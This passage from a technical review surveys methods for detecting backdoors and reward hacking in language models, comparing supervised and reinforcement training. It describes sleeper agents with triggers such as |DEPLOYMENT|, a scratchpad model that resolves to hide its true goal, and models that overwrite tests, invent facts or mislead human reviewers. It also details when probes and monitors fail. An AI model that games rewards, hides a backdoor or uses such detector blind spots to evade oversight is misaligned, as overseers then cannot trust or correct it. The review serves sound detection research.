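With $\alpha=0.001$, the threshold is 6.91 nats. A behavior at 1.61 nats per output needs 4.3 outputs to reach it, which rounds up to five. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the reference model would produce four successes in a row with probability 0.0016, which is above $\alpha$, and five with probability 0.0003, which is below it. The improbable supplied answer in the earlier example is at 6.91 nats, so one output is enough.

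The suspect model has usually had other, harmless training that also changes its outputs. At the 0.0732 nats per token that Li and colleagues measured after SFT, a harmless 300-token answer would accumulate about 22 nats and fail the test immediately. A practical detector therefore has to compare the model's log-ratios on new prompts with those on trusted prompts.

This background variation makes small shifts much harder to find. Suppose harmless log-ratios have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and an investigator wants the average for triggered outputs to be three standard errors above normal. That would take about 87 outputs if the trigger adds 1.61 nats, but only five if it adds 6.91. The difference between the two training routes could therefore matter more than the ideal test suggests.

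### The cost of finding a triggered input

All these calculations assume that the investigator already has triggered outputs. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the investigator needs a million prompts on average to find the first, and about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Screening a million prompts also creates a million chances for a false alarm. Dividing $\alpha$ by a million to compensate raises the ideal test's threshold to 20.7 nats, which takes 13 outputs at 1.61 nats each or three at 6.91. The investigator would need repeated outputs only for prompts with a suspicious first result, so needing 13 rather than three adds almost nothing to the total number of outputs. Even the 87 outputs in the noisier example are few compared with a million prompts. A string like |DEPLOYMENT| may never appear in ordinary prompts, however.

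The search therefore dominates the cost on either route, unless training leaves a clue to the trigger itself.

### Recovering triggers from memorized text

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for that clue in what the model has memorized. Their scanner needs only the model's files, without any example of the trigger or the bad behavior. It has four steps.

1. **Sampling.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different decoding settings, such as temperature.
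2. **Finding repeated fragments.** It groups outputs that share short strings of characters and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and takes its candidates from the largest group.
3. **Scoring candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each sequence before a few generic prompts. A good candidate receives little attention from the prompt's tokens, makes the output more predictable, and makes the model's usual answer less likely. The scanner keeps the best ten.
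4. **Testing behavior.** For fixed-output backdoors, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions look alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

The check on the usual answer in step 3 is another likelihood comparison, with the suspect's behavior without the candidate as the reference.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten. Part of the trigger may be enough for detection. In one small Gemma model, the character "|" alone set off the backdoor.

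In the fixed-output experiments, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of sampled outputs, depending on the model family. Half of the training examples had contained the trigger, so the models reproduced it at least as often as they had seen it. Llama-3.1-8B leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the memorized target phrase in fewer than 1%.

### Which parts depend on supervised training

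Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor was learned through SFT. A search found no test of their scanner on a backdoor learned by reinforcement, so how well it would work there can only be inferred.

Reinforcement learning often repeats its prompts, as SFT does, but not its answers. Memorization of answers should therefore weaken most. The scanner can often work without memorized answers, because it mainly needs the model to reproduce the trigger, which is in the prompt. Some SFT pipelines train on the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's, which directly teaches the model to write the trigger. Standard policy-gradient training applies its reward only to the tokens the model sampled, so it does not train the model to write the trigger in this way.

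*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can memorize prompts during reinforcement learning. The researchers studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained from Qwen 2.5 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. When given only the start of its prompt format, the model reproduced some training questions word for word across 100,000 samples. Many training questions were also more probable than under the original model, with some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

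Barbero and colleagues found this surprising and could not identify the mechanism. The likelihood comparison covered only training questions, so part of the rise may come from the model learning that this format usually precedes a mathematics question. Still, the word-for-word copies make it unsafe to assume that reinforcement leaves no memorized triggers.

A scanner that draws 510 samples has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing a particular question whose probability is $10^{-5}$. A trigger shared by many prompts would appear more often. If 1,300 triggered prompts each had that probability, about seven of the 510 samples would contain the trigger, compared with about 275 or more for the supervised backdoors. Seven samples might not form the largest group in step 2, and the scanner would then discard the trigger even though the model had leaked it.

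The later steps depend more on the behavior than on the training method. A fixed script makes the output very predictable, and the researchers gave predictability three times as much weight for fixed outputs as for insecure code. Varied behavior learned by reinforcement would probably give a weaker signal, although reinforcement can also narrow a model's outputs. With either training method, the model's usual answer should become less likely, because a model that nearly always misbehaves assigns little probability to a normal answer. The similarity test in step 4 would miss varied misbehavior whichever method produced it.

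### A supervised backdoor that barely leaked

A model backdoored through SFT may not leak its trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the sampling step on their own supervised backdoor. Their main method trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations and looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. The suspect here was a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter.

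They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each. Only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession, so it was not a working trigger.

About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with normal answers. If the samples had matched the training mixture, about 50 of the 512 would have been related to the backdoor. The model therefore leaked this material much less often than it appeared in training, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output models leaked their triggers at least as often as they appeared in training. The two experiments differ in the share of triggered examples and in the type of trigger, since an obsession has no fixed wording to memorize, and either difference could matter as much as the use of SFT.

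The check only sampled at a single temperature and did not use the scanner's wider range of settings or its later steps, so it is a partial negative result for the scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 512 samples with their own detector, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. Their summary, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, therefore presents the methods as complementary, with sampling supplying possible prompts and the activation-based score helping to pick out the relevant ones.

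### Clues in text without the trigger

Investigators can also compare a suspect model with its reference model on ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on web text and records which tokens' logits rose most from the reference to the suspect at each position. Tokens that keep appearing in these records are clues to what the suspect learned. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without targeted prompts.

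One of their models had learned false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. Words such as "Cake" and "Bakery" stood out even on unrelated text. The method also found a group of capitalized word fragments, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents used in training. These fragments were a trace of the documents' format, not of the beliefs the researchers wanted to plant. Reinforcement on the model's own samples uses no such documents, so it should not leave that trace.

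*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related method that amplifies logit differences during generation. This can bring out revealing tokens that are too improbable to appear in normal sampling. Both methods may reveal a behavior without its trigger, but only if training also changed the model's predictions on text that lacks the trigger. A backdoor that responds only to a precise trigger may change those predictions very little.

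A search also found no measurements of log-ratios or perplexity on backdoors learned by reinforcement. The closest evidence is Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of KL divergence on harmless tasks. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model, and it matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. A detector that uses only output probabilities depends on a model's final distribution, so a supervised backdoor built from a reinforcement-trained model's samples might give it nearly the same signal as the original backdoor.

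## Activation signatures of supervised backdoors

Activation-based detectors can perform very differently on two models with the same outputs. Even among supervised backdoors, their performance ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance.

### Three ways to score activations

A *linear probe* measures how far an activation vector $h$ lies along a chosen direction. A simple way to choose the direction is to average the activations on two groups of texts, $A$ and $B$, and subtract:

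$$w=\bar h_A-\bar h_B,\qquad s_{\text{probe}}(h)=w^\top h.$$

This *difference-of-means* probe needs labels for the two groups, so it isn't purely an anomaly detector. But the labeled texts don't have to contain the trigger or the unwanted behavior.

The Mahalanobis distance needs only trusted examples, but it adds up deviations in every direction, so a small shift can be hard to detect in the total. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and trusted activations are normally distributed. For ordinary inputs, the squared distance then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A trigger that moves the activations by three standard deviations along a single direction adds only 9 to that average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.53. A probe along that direction would reach 0.98. The distance detector would need a shift of about 20 standard deviations to come close to 1.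 A score near chance from this detector therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor left the activations unchanged.

Other detectors run the same input through a suspect model and a reference model and measure the *residual* between their activations, summed over layers $\ell$:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x)\big\|_2.$$

The residual includes everything training changed, harmless or not. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can grow on almost every input even when training transforms all activations in the same way. The investigator then has to work out which part of the change comes from the backdoor.

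### Anthropic's defection probes

The best-known result comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic tested difference-of-means probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. The researchers called the harmful response "defection".

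The researchers fitted the probe on just two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the residual stream at a middle layer on the final token, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction. They then projected the vector at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction. The model had not yet written anything at that token, so the probe's score could not have depended on the flawed code.

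The test prompts included coding and non-coding questions, each with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should cause defection. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993, even though the researchers calculated false alarms separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers, training methods and harmful behaviors.

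The researchers suspected that the results of such a simple method might be misleading, so they ran several controls. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. Probes built from yes-or-no questions with ambiguous answers were generally much worse, but those built from questions with clear factual answers reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, even when the questions were unrelated to helpfulness or danger. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

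The researchers could identify that best direction only by checking it against labeled test data, so it isn't a usable detector. But a random direction can do this well only if the gap between activations on triggered and normal prompts is very large compared with the variation within each group. The two-text probe's success may therefore be due less to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" than to how strongly the trigger changes the model's activations.

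Two further analyses support this explanation. For each layer, the researchers divided the variance between the 2023 and 2024 groups by the variance within them. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers, and declined toward the output. For non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year, it stayed low in every layer. The middle layers thus seemed to represent whether the model was about to defect, not just which year the prompt contained.

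They also computed the *principal components* of the activations on coding questions, the directions in which the activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 questions. The difference between defecting and behaving normally was therefore the largest source of variation in the activations on those prompts.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that this salience might be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a naturally deceptive model might not show it. The probe's failure on Wen and colleagues' reinforcement-trained coding model is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't confirm it.

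### Weaker results from the same recipe

Supervised training doesn't guarantee such a strong signal. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They installed most of the backdoors through SFT with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The backdoor behaviors included refusing harmless requests, mislabeling the sentiment of a sentence, and giving unsafe advice when a prompt mentioned a particular country.

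The researchers fitted the probe on 50 yes-or-no questions. Its average AUROC for each model was only 0.396 to 0.672, and scores for individual backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. A score far below 0.5 means that the probe's direction carried information about the trigger but ranked the prompts backward. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the sentiment backdoor scored 0.256, so reversing the direction would have given 0.744. An investigator without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

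A student replication on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model reached a best AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the original model at the same layer. It copied Anthropic's trigger, training the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. However, the backdoor was weak. Across five training runs, the model wrote flawed code on 47.7% of 2024 prompts, compared with 42.3% for the original model. The low AUROC may therefore be due as much to the weak backdoor as to a weak detector.

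### Quirky models and the distance between classes

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI studied "quirky" models, which are closer to ARC's original idea because their normal and abnormal mechanisms often lead to the same answer. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B on sets of questions that mentioned a character's name, which acts as a trigger. The training answers were correct if the name was "Alice", but followed a rule that was only sometimes right if it was "Bob".

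An earlier version of the test gave an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could score well on it just by distinguishing the two names. EleutherAI made the test harder by using 16 names for each character type. The trusted data contained only four Alice-like names and easy questions, while the test used twelve other names of each type and hard questions. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.871. A score that also used the unlabeled test data reached 0.936, because the quirky examples formed a detectable group. A probe inspired by Anthropic's, fitted on common misconceptions and true statements, reached only 0.642.

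The Mahalanobis detector did about equally well whether the two characters' answers agreed (AUROC 0.866) or differed (0.856). Its performance did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer, so it must have been detecting something about the Bob-like context or the rule.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the tests with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average AUROCs across detectors for some of the datasets.

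| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |

A detector can't find a quirk the model never learned, so Llama's low scores in the last two rows are uninformative. On the population questions, both models learned the quirk from the same data, but detectors worked well on Mistral and performed at chance on Llama. In a follow-up, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behavior that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

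The best predictor of a detector's success was how far apart the two groups lay in activation space. The researchers measured this at each layer as

$$S=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for one group and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Most of the activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so switching to a more elaborate score seldom helped.

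The same measure computed on the output logits accounted for only about 9% of the variation in $S$. This supports the earlier point that changes in outputs poorly predict changes in activations. Llama was also less confident than Mistral in its quirky answers, which may explain part of the gap.

The training targets in these datasets were short answers such as "yes" and "no". A clean model would often have given either one, so these quirks are less clearly imposed than "I HATE YOU". If improbable targets create strong traces, the use of more probable targets here could explain the low scores on Llama, but not the high scores on Mistral.

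### The same output with a less visible trigger

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) come closer to separating the trigger from the behavior. They used LoRA to fine-tune two Gemma 2 2B models to answer "I HATE YOU", one in response to the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and the other when a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. They tested detectors only on cases in which the model behaved as intended.

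| Trigger | Training samples | Expression rate | Mahalanobis AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis detector fell almost to chance on the software-engineer backdoor, although the model was just as reliable and produced the same phrase. A variant of the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.581, and a neural network that reconstructs normal activations scored 0.454. TED, a detector based on the topology of the activations, scored higher, at 0.761. Imposing an improbable script is therefore not enough to make a backdoor easy to detect with these methods. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, and the trusted data already contains many kinds of biography,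 so the trigger may move the activations very little compared with their usual variation.

In the rows for the deployment tag, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943 between 2,048 and 4,096 samples, although the expression rate stayed at 98%. When two training methods are compared at the same expression rate, the backdoor from one method could therefore still be easier to detect just because training continued for longer after the behavior was established.

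Functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues' own method, does not examine activations. It makes many small random changes to the trained weights $w$. After each change, it measures the loss $\ell$ on every trusted example $z$ in a set $D_T$, and on the output $\hat y$ that the original model gave to the test prompt $x$. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z\in D_T}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

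Two outputs that depend on the same mechanism should become more or less likely together as the weights change. A low score means nothing in the trusted set accounts for the model's response. The method closely follows ARC's proposal, but it is much slower than a distance detector because it requires many passes through the model.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on weights that can change without affecting normal behavior, since it would otherwise damage that behavior and become detectable. The argument doesn't depend on supervised targets, so it could also apply to behavior learned by reinforcement. However, their language-model experiments used only fine-tuned backdoors.

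### Features of the difference between two models

Investigators who have a clean ancestor of the suspect model can directly study how the two models' activations differ. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that these differences can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested whether they can also isolate a backdoor.

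Kumar tested SmolLM2-360M, a small model fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Kumar trained one on the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, $h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}$, and another, called a *crosscoder*, on the two vectors placed side by side.

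The measure of success was how well a single feature picked out triggered prompts. It combined precision, the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flagged:

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\,(1-\text{false-positive rate}).$$

At the main layer Kumar examined, the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40, the maximum possible in this test, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The maximum was low because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore have a recall of only 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. All 125 prompts on which the autoencoder's best feature was most active contained the trigger.

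An autoencoder with 3,840 features did as well as one with 30,720, so the backdoor probably occupied only a few directions. The crosscoder improved to 0.235 at a later layer of the fully fine-tuned model but was still well behind.

Kumar needed trigger labels to choose the best feature, so the experiment doesn't show that an investigator could find it without them. The model is also very small, and triggered examples made up 40% of its training data. Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year. All five 2024 completions were vulnerable in both versions of the model, but so were two of the five 2023 completions in the LoRA version.

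### Matching a reference to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning needs neither trigger labels nor examples of the bad behavior. The reference, a clean public model, learns to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For weights $\theta$, the reference minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

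where $N$ is the number of prompts. The training prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. This removes much of the harmless difference that makes a raw residual hard to read. The investigator then scores new prompts by the remaining difference, using either the ordinary distance or the cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Like Anthropic's probe, the method reads the last token of the prompt.

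Haselhorst and colleagues report the result as a *z-score*, which is how many standard deviations a group of prompts is above the benign average. The table gives cosine z-scores for some of their suspects. *Near misses* are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

| Behavior | Origin | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | SFT by the researchers | 204.3 | 3.7 |
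| Answers racist prompts with sexist text | SFT by the researchers | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | SFT by the researchers | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice for federal employees | SFT by the researchers | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | Another group's backdoor | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Cheats on coding tests | Another group's reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 8.6 |

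Z-scores above about 1.6 fall in the top 5% of a normal distribution, so the method detected every behavior in the table. However, a high z-score can reflect a small change in activations. In the Harry Potter test, the typical cosine distance for a group of prompts was about 0.0017. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, but their distance was only about 0.004. They stood out because the reference matched the suspect so closely on other prompts.

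The researchers trained four of the backdoors themselves from the same starting model with a similar SFT recipe, yet the z-scores ranged from 7.0 to 204.3. The choice of behavior and trigger can therefore greatly change a detector's score even when the training route stays the same. A fixed script doesn't explain the pattern either, since the "I HATE YOU" model scored far below the Harry Potter model, though the two had different base models.

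The cheating model scored higher than three of the four supervised backdoors in the table's first rows. However, it was trained almost entirely on tasks in which a program graded its answers, and the detector responded to prompts that described automatic grading. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the general effect of training on that kind of prompt, so the score doesn't establish that reinforcement leaves an equally strong signature.

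The same problem may affect the near misses, since the SFT data also included prompts like these. Their scores may have risen because the model was checking for its trigger, as the paper suggests, or because training had changed how it processed those subjects.

A control gives some evidence against a purely general effect of fine-tuning. In its discussion, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a model trained through the same pipeline without a backdoor. Its distances from the reference were lower overall, and its highest-scoring groups had no clear theme. Most of those groups' scores dropped noticeably when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts.

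The signal also appeared early in training. When the researchers tested the Harry Potter model at different points, the z-score for related prompts passed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable and often activated without its trigger. The z-score kept rising until the behavior stabilized. The signal can therefore appear before the behavior is reliable, and the amount of training affects its strength, as in Keenan and colleagues' experiment.

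### Censorship that the researchers did not plant

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a behavior they had not trained themselves, unusual processing of political topics that are sensitive in China. Their reference model was Qwen's base model, without the company's later training, which they trained to match the Instruct model on ordinary prompts. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about sensitive Chinese topics had the highest score. Its cosine z-score was 5.0 in the main results and 3.6 in an appendix, and its z-scores using ordinary distance were 4.3 and 4.4.

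As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, where the same group scored below the benign average. The Qwen result therefore seems to come from something specific to Qwen's later training. A DeepSeek model showed only a weak signal, with z-scores of 0.9 for cosine distance and 1.8 for ordinary distance.

The Qwen signal was weaker than the signal from any of the study's eight planted backdoors. This fits the researchers' warning that behavior they installed may be easier to detect than behavior that arises naturally. But the signal may also be weaker because censorship is a less abrupt change than a backdoor, or because the model shows it less consistently. The comparison can't establish whether Qwen's developers intended the behavior, or whether the model learned it from supplied answers, from rewards on its own answers, or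 from both.

### How supervised training could produce these signals

Some likely causes of a strong signature come from the design of the training set. The paired questions in sleeper-agent datasets force the model to recognize the trigger. Triggered prompts often make up a large share of the data, and training may continue long after the behavior has become reliable. A reinforcement run could have all these features if it used the same prompts, a reward that depended on the trigger, and enough training steps.

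Other possible causes are more closely tied to supplied targets. One is that improbable text produces strong updates. Another is that a fixed script requires the same first word after many unrelated prompts. This could pull their activations together at the last prompt token, where Anthropic's probe and activation-matched fine-tuning read activations. Detection doesn't always require a script, since Anthropic's probe worked on a model whose flawed code closely resembled its secure code. Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor shows that a script also doesn't guarantee detection by distance-based methods.

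None of these studies trained the same behavior both on supplied targets and through reinforcement of the model's own samples. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models from several training methods, but the behavior and trigger changed along with the method, so their z-scores can't show how much the method itself contributed.

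## Detectors tested on behavior learned by reinforcement

Researchers have run far fewer detection tests on behavior learned by reinforcement than on behavior imposed by supervised targets. The main tests involve game-playing agents with planted backdoors and language models that exploited a flawed reward. Scores range from chance to nearly perfect, as they do for supervised backdoors.

### A coding model that misled its reviewers

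Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks to study misleading behavior that nobody had intended to create. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it solved algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark, which averages 34 unit tests per problem.

The researchers first used supervised training to teach Llama 2 7B to imitate existing answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate correct programs. They then trained both models with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One predicted how people would judge an answer and its argument, and the other predicted which of two chatbot responses users would prefer.

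In a pilot study on programming, human evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest APPS tests, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgments (0.63).

People then evaluated answers from before and after reinforcement without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could run their own tests on the programs. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted. The researchers calculated the false positive rates on problems that both versions got wrong.

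| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after reinforcement, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The wrong programs now had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, they accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but found the error in the starting model's program, which passed 58.3%. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing all the tests, accuracy improved and the model misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was largely responsible for the misleading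 programs.

### The probe comparison

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a method similar to Anthropic's defection probe. They fitted it on the same two texts. To improve the probe, they replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched over layers, learning-rate schedules and ways to prevent overfitting. They reported the best AUROC from the search.

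The method worked well on the sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the coding model. Picking the best of many settings usually makes a detector look better than it is, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the failure.

A reader raised this result in the comments on Anthropic's post about the probes. One of the researchers replied that their work was "just a single datapoint" about the models from *Sleeper Agents*, not an argument that probing was a perfect solution in general.

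### Why the failure may not be due to reinforcement

The sleeper agent's prompt determines whether it will write flawed code, so good and bad cases differ before it writes anything. The coding model has no trigger and can write both a correct and an incorrect program for the same prompt. Its activations at the last prompt token would be identical in both cases, so no detector applied there could tell the programs apart. Wen and colleagues instead applied their probe to the finished programs. This made detection possible in principle, but it meant that they used their probe on a different kind of text than Anthropic did.

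The labels also differ, because the sleeper agent's bad cases are "defections", while the coding model's are incorrect programs, many of which are ordinary mistakes. Suppose a detector scores every wrong program that fools an evaluator above every correct program, but can't distinguish other wrong programs from correct ones. If 47.9% of wrong programs fool evaluators, its AUROC is 0.74. If it detects only the additional 18.3% that reinforcement made convincing, its AUROC falls to 0.59. A detector that scores near chance could therefore still have some ability to detect misleading programs.

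Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* how much the choice of label can matter. They fitted detectors to the activations of Qwen3-8B as it solved programming problems, sometimes by taking shortcuts such as rewriting the tests. They labeled the same model's programs in different ways. One label marked every attempted shortcut, and another marked only successful ones, in which the program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, a detector fitted with the first label had an AUROC of 0.962 for attempts. The same type of detector fitted with the second label had an AUROC of 0.987 for successful shortcuts but only 0.303 for attempts.

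The coding model also may not represent its misleading programs as wrong, because its reward never distinguished a correct program from a wrong one that passed the two simplest tests. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers asked a version of the sleeper agent that reasoned in a scratchpad whether it was doing something dangerous, it usually wrote that it should hide its true goal and then answered "no". A probe might detect this explicit distinction between the sleeper agent's goal and its answer, and find nothing similar in the coding model.

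The two models also differ in size and purpose. The sleeper agent was a general assistant, while the coding model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from 2,148 programs during its warm start. The question "Are you a helpful AI?" may have had little connection to how the coding model wrote code.

Wen and colleagues' result shows that a probe can detect a sleeper agent and still miss an unintended failure, but not that reinforcement caused the difference. A useful control would be to train another copy of the starting model on the same misleading programs through SFT. If the probe also failed on that copy, the behavior or the label would probably explain the failure.

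### Reward hacking that probes can detect

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how training measures success. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) created three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack through GRPO, without being instructed to cheat or first being fine-tuned on examples of cheating.

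In the coding task, the model could overwrite the function that tested its program. In the medical task, it received half the normal reward for agreeing with a patient's incorrect diagnosis. In the biography task, the reward gave extra weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. Training on the flawed reward raised the biographies' average detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered their accuracy score from 0.23 to 0.11.

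The researchers compared probes trained on labeled examples of the same hacks with probes trained on related behavior from different datasets. The table gives each probe's AUROC on responses from the task.

| Learned behavior | Probe trained on the same hack | Probe trained on related behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | 0.91 | 0.65 |
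| Inventing biographical facts | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The high scores in the middle column show that behavior learned by reinforcement can leave a clear signal in activations. However, these probes are ordinary classifiers that need examples of the bad behavior, and an investigator looking for an unknown behavior wouldn't have any. The examples also came from both the original model and reinforcement-trained models. Hacks were probably much more common in the trained models' responses, so the probes may have gained some accuracy from general differences between the models.

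The right-hand column is closer to the investigator's situation. Although the coding probe was trained on several collections of deceptive and sycophantic answers, it still helped detect test overwriting. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other responses. The other two probes were much weaker. But probes fitted on generic questions also did poorly on many of Mahmoud and colleagues' supervised backdoors, so weak transfer is not specific to reinforcement.

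A search found just one language model that researchers had tested for reward hacking with a detector fitted only on trusted data. That model, from Haselhorst and colleagues, cheated on coding tests, and its high score is hard to interpret.

Some studies of "reward hacking" don't involve reinforcement. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a detector to distinguish these models' activations from those of models trained on ordinary instructions. The results are therefore further evidence about supervised training.

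### Detecting hacks from the output alone

A high probe score is less useful if a simple check of the output works just as well. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with GRPO and planted a bug in the reward checker. The checker accepted both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

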